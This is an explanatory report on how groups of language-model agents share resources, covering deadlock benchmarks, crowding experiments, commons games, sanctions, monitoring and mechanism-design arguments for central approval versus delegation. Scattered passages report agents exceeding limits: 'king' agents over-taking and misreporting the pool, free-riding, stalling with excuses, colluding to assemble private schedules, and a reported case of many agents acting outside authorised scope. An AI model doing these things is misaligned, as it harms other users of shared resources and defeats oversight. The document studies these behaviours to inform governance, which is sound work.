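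The instruction to predict the neighbours' actions also included advice to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab at the same time, so its success is only weak evidence that prediction alone helps.

### How costly turn-taking is

Judging by the first table, GPT-5.2 agents eat about three quarters fewer meals when they take turns. Hasan and BusiReddyGari define throughput as the number of meals the whole group eats per step. But their paper is inconsistent about whether a step, when agents take turns, is one agent's action or one action by each of the five.

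The random agents' results suggest that a step in turn-taking is one action. These agents ignore what they see, so over a full round they should eat about as much in turns as simultaneously, yet their throughput is six times lower when they take turns. If a step is one action, GPT-5.2 ate 0.115 meals per model call when taking turns and 0.446 ÷ 5 = 0.089 when acting simultaneously. Turn-taking would then need fewer calls per meal but almost four times as much time, if every call lasts equally long, because simultaneous calls run in parallel.

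This reading also weakens the comparison of deadlock rates. In 30 steps of turn-taking, each of five agents acts only six times, so it has fewer chances to get stuck than an agent that acts in all 30.

Throughput also understates the harm of deadlock. An episode ends when the group deadlocks, so a group that eats five meals in ten steps and then deadlocks scores 0.5, even though a real group would stay stuck and eat nothing more. Claude Opus 4.5 could therefore deadlock in more than half of its simultaneous episodes and still score slightly higher than GPT-5.2.

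### Does the protocol decide, or the model?

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that whether agents deadlock depends on the protocol (the rules for when they talk and act) and not on the choice of model. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash support the claim about the protocol, since its deadlock rate fell from 90 per cent to zero when only the instructions or the timing of messages changed. However, zero deadlocks in 20 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to 16 per cent.

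Under the same protocol, deadlock ranged from 25 to 90 per cent depending on the model. Taking turns eliminated deadlock for three models but left Claude Opus 4.5 at 60 per cent and Grok 4.1 at 25. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute this to a stronger tendency to wait in these two models and expect that a different prompt would reduce it. They may be right, but that means the protocol has to suit the model. They tested the discussion rounds and special instructions only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it is unknown whether three rounds of discussion would also reduce deadlock in the other models.

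Group size had a large effect too. With ten agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in only 10 per cent of episodes and Llama 4 Maverick in 16.7 per cent. Larger groups may deadlock less often without coordinating better, because a deadlock requires every fork to be held and a single agent that holds back prevents it. If each agent independently reached for its left fork nine times in ten, all of them would do so 59 per cent of the time in a group of five, but only 35 per cent in a group of ten. Random agents show the same trend, with deadlock in about 60 per cent of episodes in groups of three, 13.3 per cent in groups of five and none in groups of ten.

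All five models date from 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated DPBench with newer ones in a published study. The closest later test is in *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of Qwen3.5, an open model from February 2026, had to collect eight objects within ten steps without communicating, and whenever both chose the same object, neither got it. Each copy followed a reasoning procedure in which it divided the objects among the whole team and then took its own share. When the agents had identical descriptions and the model's output had no randomness, they succeeded in 0.7 per cent of episodes. When they differed only in their labels, "A0" and "A1", they succeeded in 92.7 per cent.

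More randomness was a poor substitute for the label. It raised the success of agents with identical descriptions to between 11 and 13 per cent. Yuan and colleagues prove that this has a ceiling. Two agents that draw from the same distribution over eight objects choose different ones with probability at most 7/8. To finish in the minimum of four steps, they would have to succeed again with six, four and two objects left, which gives at most

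7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27.

The label wasn't sufficient either. Without randomness, agents that had labels but not the reasoning procedure completed no episodes, because a name like "Leader" doesn't determine which object is whose. The results depended on both the protocol and the model, since the procedure works only if the model applies it consistently.

How well a prompt for random behaviour works depends even more on the model. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), four agents each decided whether to take part in a task, with a target participation rate of one in three. When all of them saw the same identifier, reasoning models such as GPT-6 Sol compared its leading digits with a threshold and so reached the same decision. Giving each agent a separate random number made their choices nearly independent. It is therefore safer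 to have software draw each agent's delay at random than to ask the agent to invent one.

### Crowding onto the same free resource

Identical agents can also collide when none of them holds a resource. In the earlier example of four agents and two servers, all four could see that one server was empty and move there together. Economists call this the El Farol problem, after a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't full. A forecast that everyone shares makes itself wrong. As *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* explains, the bar stays empty if everybody expects a crowd, and everybody comes if they all expect it to be empty.

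Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, observed this with 16 copies of GPT-6 Luna, a model running with little or no extended reasoning. Each had one job to run on one of two servers. Server A could finish six jobs per round and server B two, so 16 jobs could have taken two rounds. Instead:

1. All 16 agents chose A, which finished 6 jobs and rejected 10.
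2. The 10 rejected agents saw that B had been idle, and all of them switched to it. B finished 2.
3. The remaining 8 all went back to A, which finished 6.
4. The last 2 jobs finished in the fourth round.

All 12 groups followed this sequence. When the agents couldn't see how many requests each server had received, most of the rejected agents tried A again, and the groups finished sooner. Sharing accurate counts slowed the groups down because every agent reacted to them in the same way and at full strength, like the price-setter with too large a step.

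In a second test, nine agents had one round left and learned that server A was working again after a failure. A could finish up to six jobs and B up to two, so the agents could finish eight in total, for example by sending seven requests to A and two to B. Copies of GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A and finished about six jobs. Any one agent could have gained by switching to B, which would certainly have run its job, while A had room for only six of the nine. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used both servers but sent too many jobs to B, and finished 4.88 on average. Agents choosing at random, each with a 74 per cent chance of picking A, would have finished 7.40 on average.

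Ezaki and colleagues then added a number to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. When the nine numbers differed, copies of GPT-6.1 Sol finished an average of 7.25 jobs instead of 6.00, and copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite finished 7.25 instead of 5.04. When all nine agents had the same number, the averages were only 5.12 and 5.50, although the individual prompts were the same and only their grouping had changed. The improvement therefore came from the difference between agents. But Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers, and GPT-6 Luna almost ignored them. Haiku needed an explicit rule that sent agents with low numbers to B and the rest to A, which raised its average to 7.46. Luna did not follow that rule reliably.

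Copies of a model don't necessarily learn from experience to spread out. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini repeatedly chose between two equal roads. A trip took 20 + 80n/50 minutes on a road with n agents, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. On one day of one run, 29 agents took the first road and 21 took the second. The next day, all 29 switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, which put 48 on the second road. Across runs, almost every agent changed roads every day, and trips averaged 96 minutes, whereas they would have averaged 60.8 if each agent had chosen by coin toss.

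Advice about the emptier road reduced the average to 64 minutes. Adding a warning that other drivers might follow the same advice raised it to 95 minutes, because about 96 per cent of the agents stayed on the crowded road in anticipation of a rush to the other one. Human groups that received the same warning stayed close to an even split. Warning only 5 agents in a group of 20 worked better than warning all or none of them, because the two subgroups then tended to choose different roads. Agents from two other model families also shifted away from the emptier road but didn't almost all choose the same one.

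Mixing different models may not reliably produce such variety. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) says that research on simpler programs found that groups with diverse, uncorrelated strategies keep demand near capacity. But Johnson's *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) found that mixing language models increased overload when the resource was scarce. The agents in that study knew neither the capacity nor how many other agents there were. It is also hard to predict how different models will respond to the same information. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari had agents move around a circle. All the groups of GPT agents synchronized when given numerical summaries, and none did when given histograms. Claude agents showed the reverse when the agents' influence on one another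 was strong. A rule-setter who wants agents to spread out can rely more on assigning them different roles than on mixing models.

Crowding also does no harm if there is enough slack. When Ezaki and colleagues reduced the nine waiting jobs to six, or allowed one more round, Claude Haiku 5.5 still sent every job to server A, and all of them finished.

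## Why an agent would keep to the limit

Quotas, prices and fixed orders for taking locks keep agents within a limit only if the agents follow them. Suppose the testing agent has a quota of 25 compute units but could finish its work today with 40. It may stay at 25 because its software blocks jobs beyond the quota, because its developers built or trained it to respect quotas, or because it would lose more than it gained by going over.

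Hard caps, training and incentives can each fail. A hard cap works whatever the agent is trying to do, but only on actions that pass through the software that enforces it. If the agent can rent computing time elsewhere and charge it to the company, the cap won't stop it. Training can cover actions that nobody listed, but it gives a rule-setter little assurance about agents from other developers. Incentives can influence agents from any developer, as long as they respond to penalties and someone is likely to notice a breach.

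### The temptation to break a social law

The original theory of social laws relied on agents being built to obey. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, objected that obedience may not be "stable", because an agent that can count on the others to obey might do better by breaking the law. Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, had already illustrated the problem with a warehouse shared by robots from several designers. One law requires every robot to return its tools to their storage place. A new designer, under pressure to deliver better performance, programs a robot to skip this step. That robot saves time, but the other robots fail at their tasks.

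In one model, the temptation to break the law is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each agent does better by breaking the law whatever the other does, but both do worse if both break it than if both obey. Agents repeatedly meet in random pairs. Each gets 2 if both obey and −5 if both break the law. If only one breaks it, that agent gets 10 and the other gets −10.

Their remedy is for the designer to turn some of its own agents into punishers, which obey the law until they detect a violation and then stop cooperating. A violator gets −5 when it meets a punisher, which is 7 less than it would get if both obeyed. When it meets an ordinary law-abiding agent, it gets 10, which is 8 more. With p punishers and c ordinary agents, breaking the law therefore doesn't pay if

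7p > 8c.

In this game, at least 17 of 30 law-abiding agents would have to be punishers. Harsher punishment reduces that number. If a violator lost 80 instead of 7 when it met a punisher, three would be enough.

The choice of law also affects how much an agent can gain by breaking it. Brafman and Tennenholtz change the game so that two obedient agents get 0 each. A right-of-way law, which gives one agent 10 and the other −10, then has the same total payoff as a law that restrains both, and the payoffs even out over time if the agents are equally likely to be in either position. Either agent could gain 10 by breaking the law that restrains both. Only the agent that has to give way could gain by breaking the right-of-way law, and it would gain just 5, so the designer would need fewer punishers.

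If the other agents know about the punishers and maximise their expected payoff, none of them breaks the law and the punishers never have to act. Language-model agents may not calculate this way. The threat of punishment doesn't deter an agent that breaks a law by mistake or never works out how much the punishment would lower its payoff. The punishers then have to carry out the threat, which lowers their own payoffs as well.

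### When future losses outweigh a gain

Agents that keep working together can do without special punishers if a violator has enough future cooperation to lose. Suppose that breaking the rule brings a one-time gain of g and then a loss of l in every later round, and that after each round there is a chance d of another one. The expected loss is

l(d + d² + d³ + …) = d·l/(1 − d),

so the breach isn't worth it if

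g ≤ d·l/(1 − d), or equivalently d ≥ g/(g + l).

Suppose the testing agent would gain 30 by exceeding its quota today, but would then lose 10 a day because the other agents would refuse to transfer quota to it. It has reason to comply if d, the chance of continuing to work together each day, is at least 30/40 = 0.75, which corresponds to three more days on average. If the others detect a single breach only half the time, the expected loss is halved, so d must be at least 30/35, or about 0.86, which corresponds to six more days on average.

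This incentive disappears when an agent has no future in the group. Many language-model agents run for only one task, so d is zero for them unless a record of the breach follows them into later sessions and they take those sessions into account. An agent that can return under a new name also escapes the loss. And if everyone knows which round is the last, nothing afterwards can deter a breach in that round.

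### GovSim and its greedy newcomer

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language-model agents restrain themselves when nothing forces them to. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The choices then become public and the agents discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, so a full lake can supply 50 tons a month forever. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and pollution in a river, use the same arithmetic.

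The resource lasted the full 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs with GPT-4o, the best result, and in 46.7 per cent with Claude 3 Opus. It never lasted that long with eight of the 13 models in the main results. Discussion helped the more successful models, which overused the resource by 22 per cent when they couldn't talk.

Many of the agents seem to have overused the resource more from a lack of foresight than from unwillingness to hold back. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory stating the sustainable threshold and that the resource would shrink if everyone took more. This made the resource last four months longer on average, though the sentence mentioned no reward for restraint or penalty for overuse.

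In a test of whether the restraint was robust, four copies of GPT-4o settled into a pattern for three months before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent, and the average total catch per agent fell by almost half. In one run that went well, the newcomer caught a large amount at first and reduced its catch after the others discussed it. The others could not fine or exclude the newcomer, so they could only try to persuade it.

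### Restraint among equals and under a king

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, found much more restraint in a similar game with four agents and no communication. The agents share a pool of 120 dollars, and each can take up to 30 dollars per round. Whatever they leave doubles, up to a maximum of 120 dollars, but the pool collapses if less than 12 dollars remains after a round. In the main results, five of six models kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run. The sixth, o4-mini, did so in 40 per cent of its runs.

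GPT-4o succeeded in every run of Borah's game but in only about half of the GovSim runs, so newer models don't explain the difference. The two games also have different incentives. In GovSim, an agent's reward is what it catches. In Borah's game, a dollar taken is worth 1/3 to the agent that takes it, but a dollar left in the pool is worth 1/4 to each of the four agents, including that one. The immediate gain from taking another dollar is therefore only 1/12. The cap of 30 dollars also limits what any one agent can do.

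Borah then gave one agent more power. A "boss" chooses after seeing what the others took, but has the same cap. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that is left. In the harshest version, the king can also misreport the size of the pool. Compared with the game among equals, the survival rate across all eleven models fell by 34.5 per cent under a boss, 72.7 per cent under a king and 87.3 per cent under a king who could misreport. GPT-5 sustained the pool in every run among equals and in none under a king.

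The models that failed could often identify a sustainable amount. GPT-4o-mini always chose one in a separate test, yet its groups collapsed in the first round or two under a king. The occasional groups that lasted under a king fit the condition on future losses. In the runs Borah shows in detail, the kings played by GPT-4o and o3 took little until the final round, then took a large share when there was no future harvest to protect.

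So the same model can keep to a limit in one role and break it in another. Someone who sets the rules and has seen agents comply when they were equals can't assume that those agents will still comply when given wider permissions.

### Who pays for punishment

Sanctions raise a further problem because an agent that punishes a violator usually loses something by doing so, while the whole group benefits. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this with seven agents that contributed to a common project over 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to contribute. The software multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. If all seven agents were in one group, each contributed token returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the contributor.

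Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions receive 20 extra tokens, which they can keep or spend on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment takes three away. An agent that contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens saves about 15.4. If all six other members spent one token each on punishing it, it would lose 18, more than it saved. If only five did, it would lose 15 and still gain about 0.4.

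People in the earlier experiment that this one was based on punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded. Every language model used reward more often than punishment, with punishment-to-reward ratios between 0 and 0.88. Some groups still cooperated well. Llama 3.3 70B hardly ever punished but contributed 18.71 tokens on average, slightly more than the human average of 18.3. Copies of o1-mini contributed an average of 5.39 tokens and chose the group with sanctions only 28 per cent of the time.

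It isn't clear whether the rewards caused the cooperation, since agents that tend to contribute may also tend to reward others. Groups without free-riders also give little evidence of how their members would respond to a determined violator. The software changed the agents' identifiers every round, so no agent could build a reputation or target an offender from the previous round.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models trained for step-by-step reasoning cooperated less than conventional ones, and often justified free-riding as the best choice for themselves. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, and two of the five reasoning configurations were run only once. Later evidence from another game suggests the opposite.

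### Laws that agents write for themselves

That game comes from *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) and is a successor to GovSim. Its five agents can propose laws, written as short programs, that set catch limits, impose fines, move fish between accounts or expel a member. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the fishery, and the agents vote on it. If it passes, the software applies it in every later round. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round, and one that can't cover this from its catch or savings drops out for good.

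Rehm ran eight models from four providers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 122B. When fish were plentiful, groups reached the end without anyone starving in 52.5 per cent of runs if they could only talk and in 75 per cent if they could also make laws. That difference could be due to chance after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. The figures were 0 and 2.5 per cent when the lake's capacity gradually fell until it could no longer feed all five agents, a problem that no catch limit could have solved alone.

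In the scarce version, turning on extended reasoning raised the rate among groups with laws from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. This is evidence against a general claim that reasoning makes agents worse at sharing, but it doesn't refute the earlier finding about free-riding, because the tasks and models differ.

The votes suggest that agents are reluctant to impose a severe penalty on a particular member. In a controlled test, Rehm showed agents versions of the same expulsion law. It won 8 per cent of votes when the preview named the agent that would have to leave at once, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. These laws were a way to reduce demand for fish, not necessarily to punish an offence, so voters might be less lenient towards a violator. Still, a rule-setter who wants agents to impose penalties would do well to have them agree on the penalties before anyone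 breaks a rule.

The same experiments make trained dispositions harder to rely on. Agents' approval of their own removal ranged from 2.5 to 91 per cent, depending on a single sentence added to the prompt. An agent that accepts a loss for the sake of the group in a developer's tests might refuse it when a user phrases the task differently.

### Limits that survive some violators

Since some agents may break the rules whatever the incentives, the rule-setter can leave room for them. A norm survives k violators if the limit still holds when any k agents ignore the norm and the rest follow it. Suppose n agents share a limit L and no agent can physically take more than v. The limit survives k violators if each compliant agent takes at most

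q = (L − kv)/(n − k).

For the compute budget, suppose software stops any agent at 40 units. A quota of 25 fails with one violator, because an agent that takes 40 brings the total to 115. A quota of (100 − 40)/3 = 20 keeps the total within the budget with one violator, and a quota of 10 does so with two. Without the cap, one violator could use up the whole budget, and no quota would help. With a quota of 20, however, the agents leave 20 units unused on every day that all of them comply.

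This explains part of the difference between Borah's bosses and kings. Four agents can together take 60 dollars from a full pool without shrinking it. If a boss takes its maximum of 30, the three workers can still sustain the pool by taking 9 each, for a total of 57. If they take their equal share of 15 instead, the total is 75, and the pool falls from 120 to 90, then to 30, and collapses in the third round. If a king takes everything, the others can't sustain the pool by taking less.

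If compliant agents always make up for a violator, as when workers cut back to 9 dollars to offset the boss's 30, breaking the norm becomes more attractive. A reserve set aside in advance by the rule-setter protects the limit without requiring the others to cut back. It doesn't remove the temptation, though, so the violator still needs to face some loss.

Norms that require everyone's agreement are especially fragile. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, had a professor's agent arrange a meeting with the agents of several teaching assistants. With three assistants in a group conversation, the agents succeeded in 90 per cent of runs. When one assistant's agent kept replying promptly with excuses, the success rate fell to 0 if all agents used GPT-5.4 and to 30 per cent if one of them used Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody had specified how many people had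 to attend, and a rule that three of the four were enough would have let the others proceed without the stalling agent. Agents that tell different partners different things, a behaviour computer scientists call a Byzantine fault, are harder to guard against.

### Monitoring and graduated sanctions

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) studied communities that had managed their own fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, some for centuries. In the ones that lasted, the monitors were usually users or people who answered to them. A first offender might pay a small fine, and penalties grew with the seriousness of the offence and with repetition.

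Monitoring was often a by-product of using the resource. In some Spanish irrigation systems, farmers took water in turns, and the next farmer waited nearby and could see whether the current one kept the water too long. Similarly, an agent waiting for a file lock has a reason to notice when the holder keeps it beyond the agreed time, so the system doesn't need a separate inspector.

Small first fines can work, according to Ostrom, because many users are willing to comply as long as most others do. A small fine reminds the offender that people are watching and reassures everyone else that the rule still applies. It would not stop someone who only compares the fine with the gain. By the earlier arithmetic, if a breach is worth 30 and others detect it half the time, a single fine has to be at least 60 to deter that person. This is why repeated offences need heavier penalties.

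Graduated sanctions also limit the damage from mistaken accusations. Suppose a monitor wrongly reports a compliant agent on one day in 50. A group that excludes agents after one report would lose a compliant agent after 50 days on average, compared with 150 days if it waits for three reports. This matters for language-model agents, which can misread a rule or each other's logs.

### Whether enforcement needs a centre

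A group without a central approver may still need a way to detect and punish violations. Suppose the testing agent takes 40 units when its quota is 25. The other three agents could refuse to transfer quota to it for a week. Software could deduct the extra 15 units from its quota for the next day. Or a monitor could review the logs and decide what to do.

Peer enforcement needs no central approver, but the agents have to notice a breach and be willing to respond even though doing so leaves them worse off. The models' preference for rewards suggests that some will let violations pass. Peers also provide no safeguard if they join in the violation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had acted together outside their authorised scope.

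Automatic enforcement spares individual agents the burden of penalising others, so their reluctance to do it no longer matters. It needs no central enforcer if each agent's own software applies the deduction. However, the penalty can depend only on what the software can measure. The software can count the units the testing agent used over its quota, but it can't determine whether the agent was fixing an emergency or ignoring the rule. An agent that can change its own software can also remove the penalty.

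A central monitor can weigh such circumstances and compare evidence from different agents. Chugh and colleagues point out that an agent with only a local view may be unable to detect collusion. In one of their scenarios, several agents each ask for a professor's availability on a different weekday, and someone combines the answers into a full weekly calendar. Each request looks harmless alone. A monitor that sees all of them could recognise the pattern, but it would need access to many private conversations.

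Unlike an approver, a central monitor doesn't make agents wait, but it does concentrate power. Borah's kings show the risk of giving that power to an agent that also draws on the resource. Rehm let one of the five agents enact laws without a vote, which made it more like a central lawmaker than a monitor. Under severe scarcity, 15 per cent of these groups finished without anyone starving, compared with 2.5 per cent under majority vote, but the difference was not statistically significant.

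Chugh and colleagues propose combining the methods. Software would block messages that are invalid in the current task, agents would check what they receive, and a later investigation could lead to consequences for what got through. Their design depends on a service that establishes each agent's identity. Even peer sanctions need something like this, because agents can't refuse future cooperation to a violator they don't recognise.

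## Permission or delegation: the arguments from mechanism design

Sanctions come only after a breach, whereas a central approver could prevent it. If the approver knew enough, it could also pick the best joint action every time, leaving little reason to let agents choose for themselves. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules for groups whose members have private information and their own aims. One of its basic theorems, the revelation principle, appears to settle the question in favour of a central approver.

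### The revelation principle

Suppose the coding agent and the testing agent bargain over how to divide a compute budget. Each knows what its own jobs are worth but not what the other's are. An agent's strategy specifies what it will offer for any value its jobs might have. In equilibrium, each agent's strategy is the best reply to the other's.

A centre now offers to bargain for both agents. Each agent reports what its jobs are worth, and the centre works out what the two would have offered and carries out the resulting deal. If both report honestly, they get the division they would have reached without the centre. Neither gains by lying, because a false report makes the centre bargain as the agent would have if its jobs had a different value. The agent could have bargained that way itself and would not have gained by it.

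In general, let θᵢ stand for what agent i privately knows, sᵢ for its strategy, and g for the rule that turns the agents' actions into an outcome. The centre announces the rule

f(θ₁, …, θₙ) = g(s₁(θ₁), …, sₙ(θₙ)),

and honest reporting is then an equilibrium with the same outcomes as before. A centre can reproduce the equilibrium of any decentralised procedure this way, and it can also look for a better rule. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, note that wherever the principle holds, a centralised organisation is always at least as good as a decentralised one.

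The argument assumes that agents can trust the centre and report everything they know to it at no cost, and that the centre can process all of this information and commit in advance to a rule for using it.

### Can a centre learn enough?

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek challenged the assumption that people can report what they know to a central planner. Much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances, such as a machine standing idle, and the people on the spot can't easily pass it all on. Prices make much of this reporting unnecessary. When tin becomes scarce, its users economise because it costs more, and they don't need to know whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for tin.

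From 1960 on, Leonid Hurwicz formalized this by treating every procedure as an exchange of messages and asking how large the messages must be. An agent has to report 100 numbers to describe fully what each amount from 1 to 100 compute units is worth. With a shadow price, it reports only its demand, which is one number per round. Hurwicz and later theorists proved that in markets with diminishing benefits, and under some technical conditions, no procedure that always finds an efficient allocation can use smaller messages than a price-based one.

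The saving depends on diminishing benefits. Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal showed in 2006 that when agents want combinations of indivisible items, a procedure that guarantees the best allocation may need communication that grows exponentially with the number of items. Twenty items form 1,048,575 possible combinations, and an agent might value each differently. The result applies to every procedure, so removing the centre doesn't solve the problem. Agents can avoid it only by accepting an allocation that may not be the best, as they do with fixed quotas.

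Hayek's objection is weaker for AI agents in one respect. A company can easily copy an agent's entire log to an approver, which it can't do with an employee's experience. But the approver still needs computation to read the log. If an agent read 200,000 tokens before proposing an action, an approver must process the same 200,000 tokens to have the same information, and it must do this for every agent it supervises.

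Even with complete reports, the best joint action can be too hard to compute. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2004 that computational limits can invalidate the revelation principle. In some of their settings, a procedure with several rounds needs exponentially less communication and computation than one that collects full reports at the start.

### Trust and commitment

In the revelation principle, the centre is a rule with no interests of its own. This simplification is reasonable if one company owns all the agents and runs the centre, but not if the agents belong to competitors or the centre itself uses the resource, as the kings did in Borah's experiments.

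An honest centre may still be unable to promise that it won't use what it learns. Suppose the coding agent would like 60 units but could manage with 40. If it admits this and the centre then gives it 40, it will keep quiet next time. Alonso and colleagues assume that headquarters can't make such promises, so communication is "cheap talk", meaning that anyone can send any message without penalty and no message is binding. Then the revelation principle no longer applies, and decentralisation can be strictly better.

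A program's owner can keep a promise about how agents' information will be used more easily than a manager can, because the owner can publish the decision rule and leave it unchanged. This strengthens the case for a central program that follows a fixed rule, such as an auction, but adds little to the case for a language model that judges each request on its merits. Nobody can predict how such a model will use the information an agent submits.

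### Letting the agent choose within limits

Bengt Holmström, in work that began with his 1977 dissertation, studied a centre that commits only to a set of permitted actions and lets the better-informed agent choose freely from it. A larger set lets the agent use more of its knowledge but also gives it more room to pursue its own aims.

Suppose the right amount of server time for testing a release is θ hours, and θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The testing agent knows θ but the centre doesn't. The agent wants b hours more than that, and the centre's loss is the square of the difference between the hours used and θ.

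If the centre decides without asking the agent, its best choice is half an hour, and its average loss is 1/12. If the agent chooses freely, it always picks θ + b, so the centre's loss is b².

The centre can do slightly better by capping the time at 1 − b. The cap restrains the agent only when θ is above 1 − 2b. In those cases, the right amounts lie between 1 − 2b and 1 and average 1 − b, so the cap is exactly what the centre would choose if it knew only that the agent had reached it. These cases contribute (2/3)b³ to the average loss. The others occur with probability 1 − 2b and cost b² each, which gives a total of

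(1 − 2b)b² + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³.

The centre could also ask the agent for θ and then decide. With b = 0.1, an exact report isn't credible, because the agent would add 0.1, the centre would subtract it, and the agent would then have a reason to add more. The agent can credibly report only whether θ is above or below 0.3, after which the centre picks 0.65 or 0.15. An agent with θ = 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so an agent with a lower θ prefers 0.15, one with a higher θ prefers 0.65, and neither has a reason to lie.

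| Arrangement | Average loss | With b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre decides without information | 1/12 | 0.083 |
| Agent reports, centre decides | depends on b | 0.031 |
| Agent chooses freely | b² | 0.010 |
| Agent chooses up to a cap of 1 − b | b² − (4/3)b³ | 0.0087 |

When the bias is small, most of the gain comes from letting the agent choose, and the cap adds little. At b = 0.3, free choice gives a loss of 0.090, which is worse than an uninformed decision, while the right cap reduces the loss to 0.054. At b = 0.5, the best cap is half an hour and the agent always uses all of it, so delegation gains nothing.

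Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a centre does better to delegate than to rely on the agent's reports, as long as their conflict of interest isn't too large compared with the centre's uncertainty. In the testing example, letting the agent choose freely is better than relying on its reports whenever its bias is small enough for those reports to convey any information. Dessein also found cases in which the centre does best to give control to an intermediary.

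These calculations assume that the agent already knows θ. If finding out takes effort, a cap may not be enough. Ball and Gao (2024) show that it can help to forbid some actions in the middle, because the gap makes guessing less attractive. Suppose b is 0.1 and the testing agent's effort to find θ is equivalent to 0.1 in units of its squared error. With free choice, it guesses 0.6 hours, because checking would lower its error by only 0.083. If the rule-setter forbids amounts between 0.4 and 0.8 hours, checking lowers the error by 0.118, so the agent checks. The centre's loss falls from 0.093 to 0.015, even though the agent must sometimes pick an amount that suits neither of them.

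### Keeping a veto

Dessein found that when a centre delegates, keeping a veto typically makes it worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

The testing example shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent gets 0.5 hours whenever the centre refuses its request. The right amount is 0.55 hours and the agent wants 0.65. If the agent asked for 0.65 and the centre correctly inferred that the right amount was 0.55, the centre would refuse, because 0.5 is closer to 0.55. So the agent asks for 0.72. If the centre takes this to mean that the right amount is 0.62, it agrees, and the error is 0.17 hours instead of the 0.10 that would result if the agent chose freely. Once the centre expects such exaggeration, it learns less from every request.

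*Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes the general conclusion. In its model, a veto is better than delegation at any feasible difference in preferences if the veto makes the agent drop low-quality projects it would otherwise carry out and such projects are common enough. For example, if a bad job costs the company 30 and each review costs 1, a veto that deters every bad job saves more than it costs when more than one job in 30 would otherwise be bad.

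Much therefore depends on whether an agent drops or disguises a proposal it expects to be refused. If the approver rarely recognises bad proposals, the agent has little reason to drop one.

### Several agents that must coordinate

Delegation seems less attractive when the agents' decisions have to fit together. Alonso and colleagues modeled this with two division managers who each know only their own division's conditions. Two agents choosing data formats for programs that exchange files are in a similar position. Each benefits from a format that suits its own program, but both lose if the formats differ.

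If the ideal formats are θ₁ and θ₂ and the chosen ones d₁ and d₂, the first division's loss is

(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)²,

and the second's has the same form. The number δ measures how important coordination is. Each manager gives weight λ to their own division's loss and 1 − λ to the other's, with λ between ½ and 1. Under centralisation, both managers send a message to an impartial headquarters, which makes both decisions. Under decentralisation, they exchange one message each and then decide at the same time.

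Managers exaggerate whether they report to headquarters or talk to each other. They expect headquarters to impose a compromise, so they tell it that their needs are more unusual than they are. As coordination becomes more important, headquarters compromises more and the managers exaggerate more. When managers talk to each other, they exaggerate less as coordination becomes more important, because each wants the other to adjust and the other is more willing to do so anyway.

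Decentralisation is therefore better for any δ above zero if λ is above ½ but below 17/28 (about 0.61). For any λ above ½, it is also better if δ is small enough. Centralisation is better only when the bias λ and the need for coordination δ are both large. The table applies their formulas to a few cases and gives losses as a fraction of the total uncertainty about θ₁ and θ₂.

| Importance of coordination (δ) | λ = 0.6, centre decides | λ = 0.6, agents decide | λ = 1, centre decides | λ = 1, agents decide |
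|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.151 | 0.146 | 0.166 | 0.158 |
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.420 | 0.460 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.514 | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.572 |

When the agents care almost as much about each other as about themselves, having a centre makes little difference once coordination is important. Purely selfish agents lose noticeably more without a centre when δ is 1.

Alonso and colleagues cite General Motors as a company that coordinated without taking authority away from its divisions. In 1923, its president, Alfred Sloan, set up a committee where engineers from the divisions exchanged information, while each division's manager kept control over its operations.

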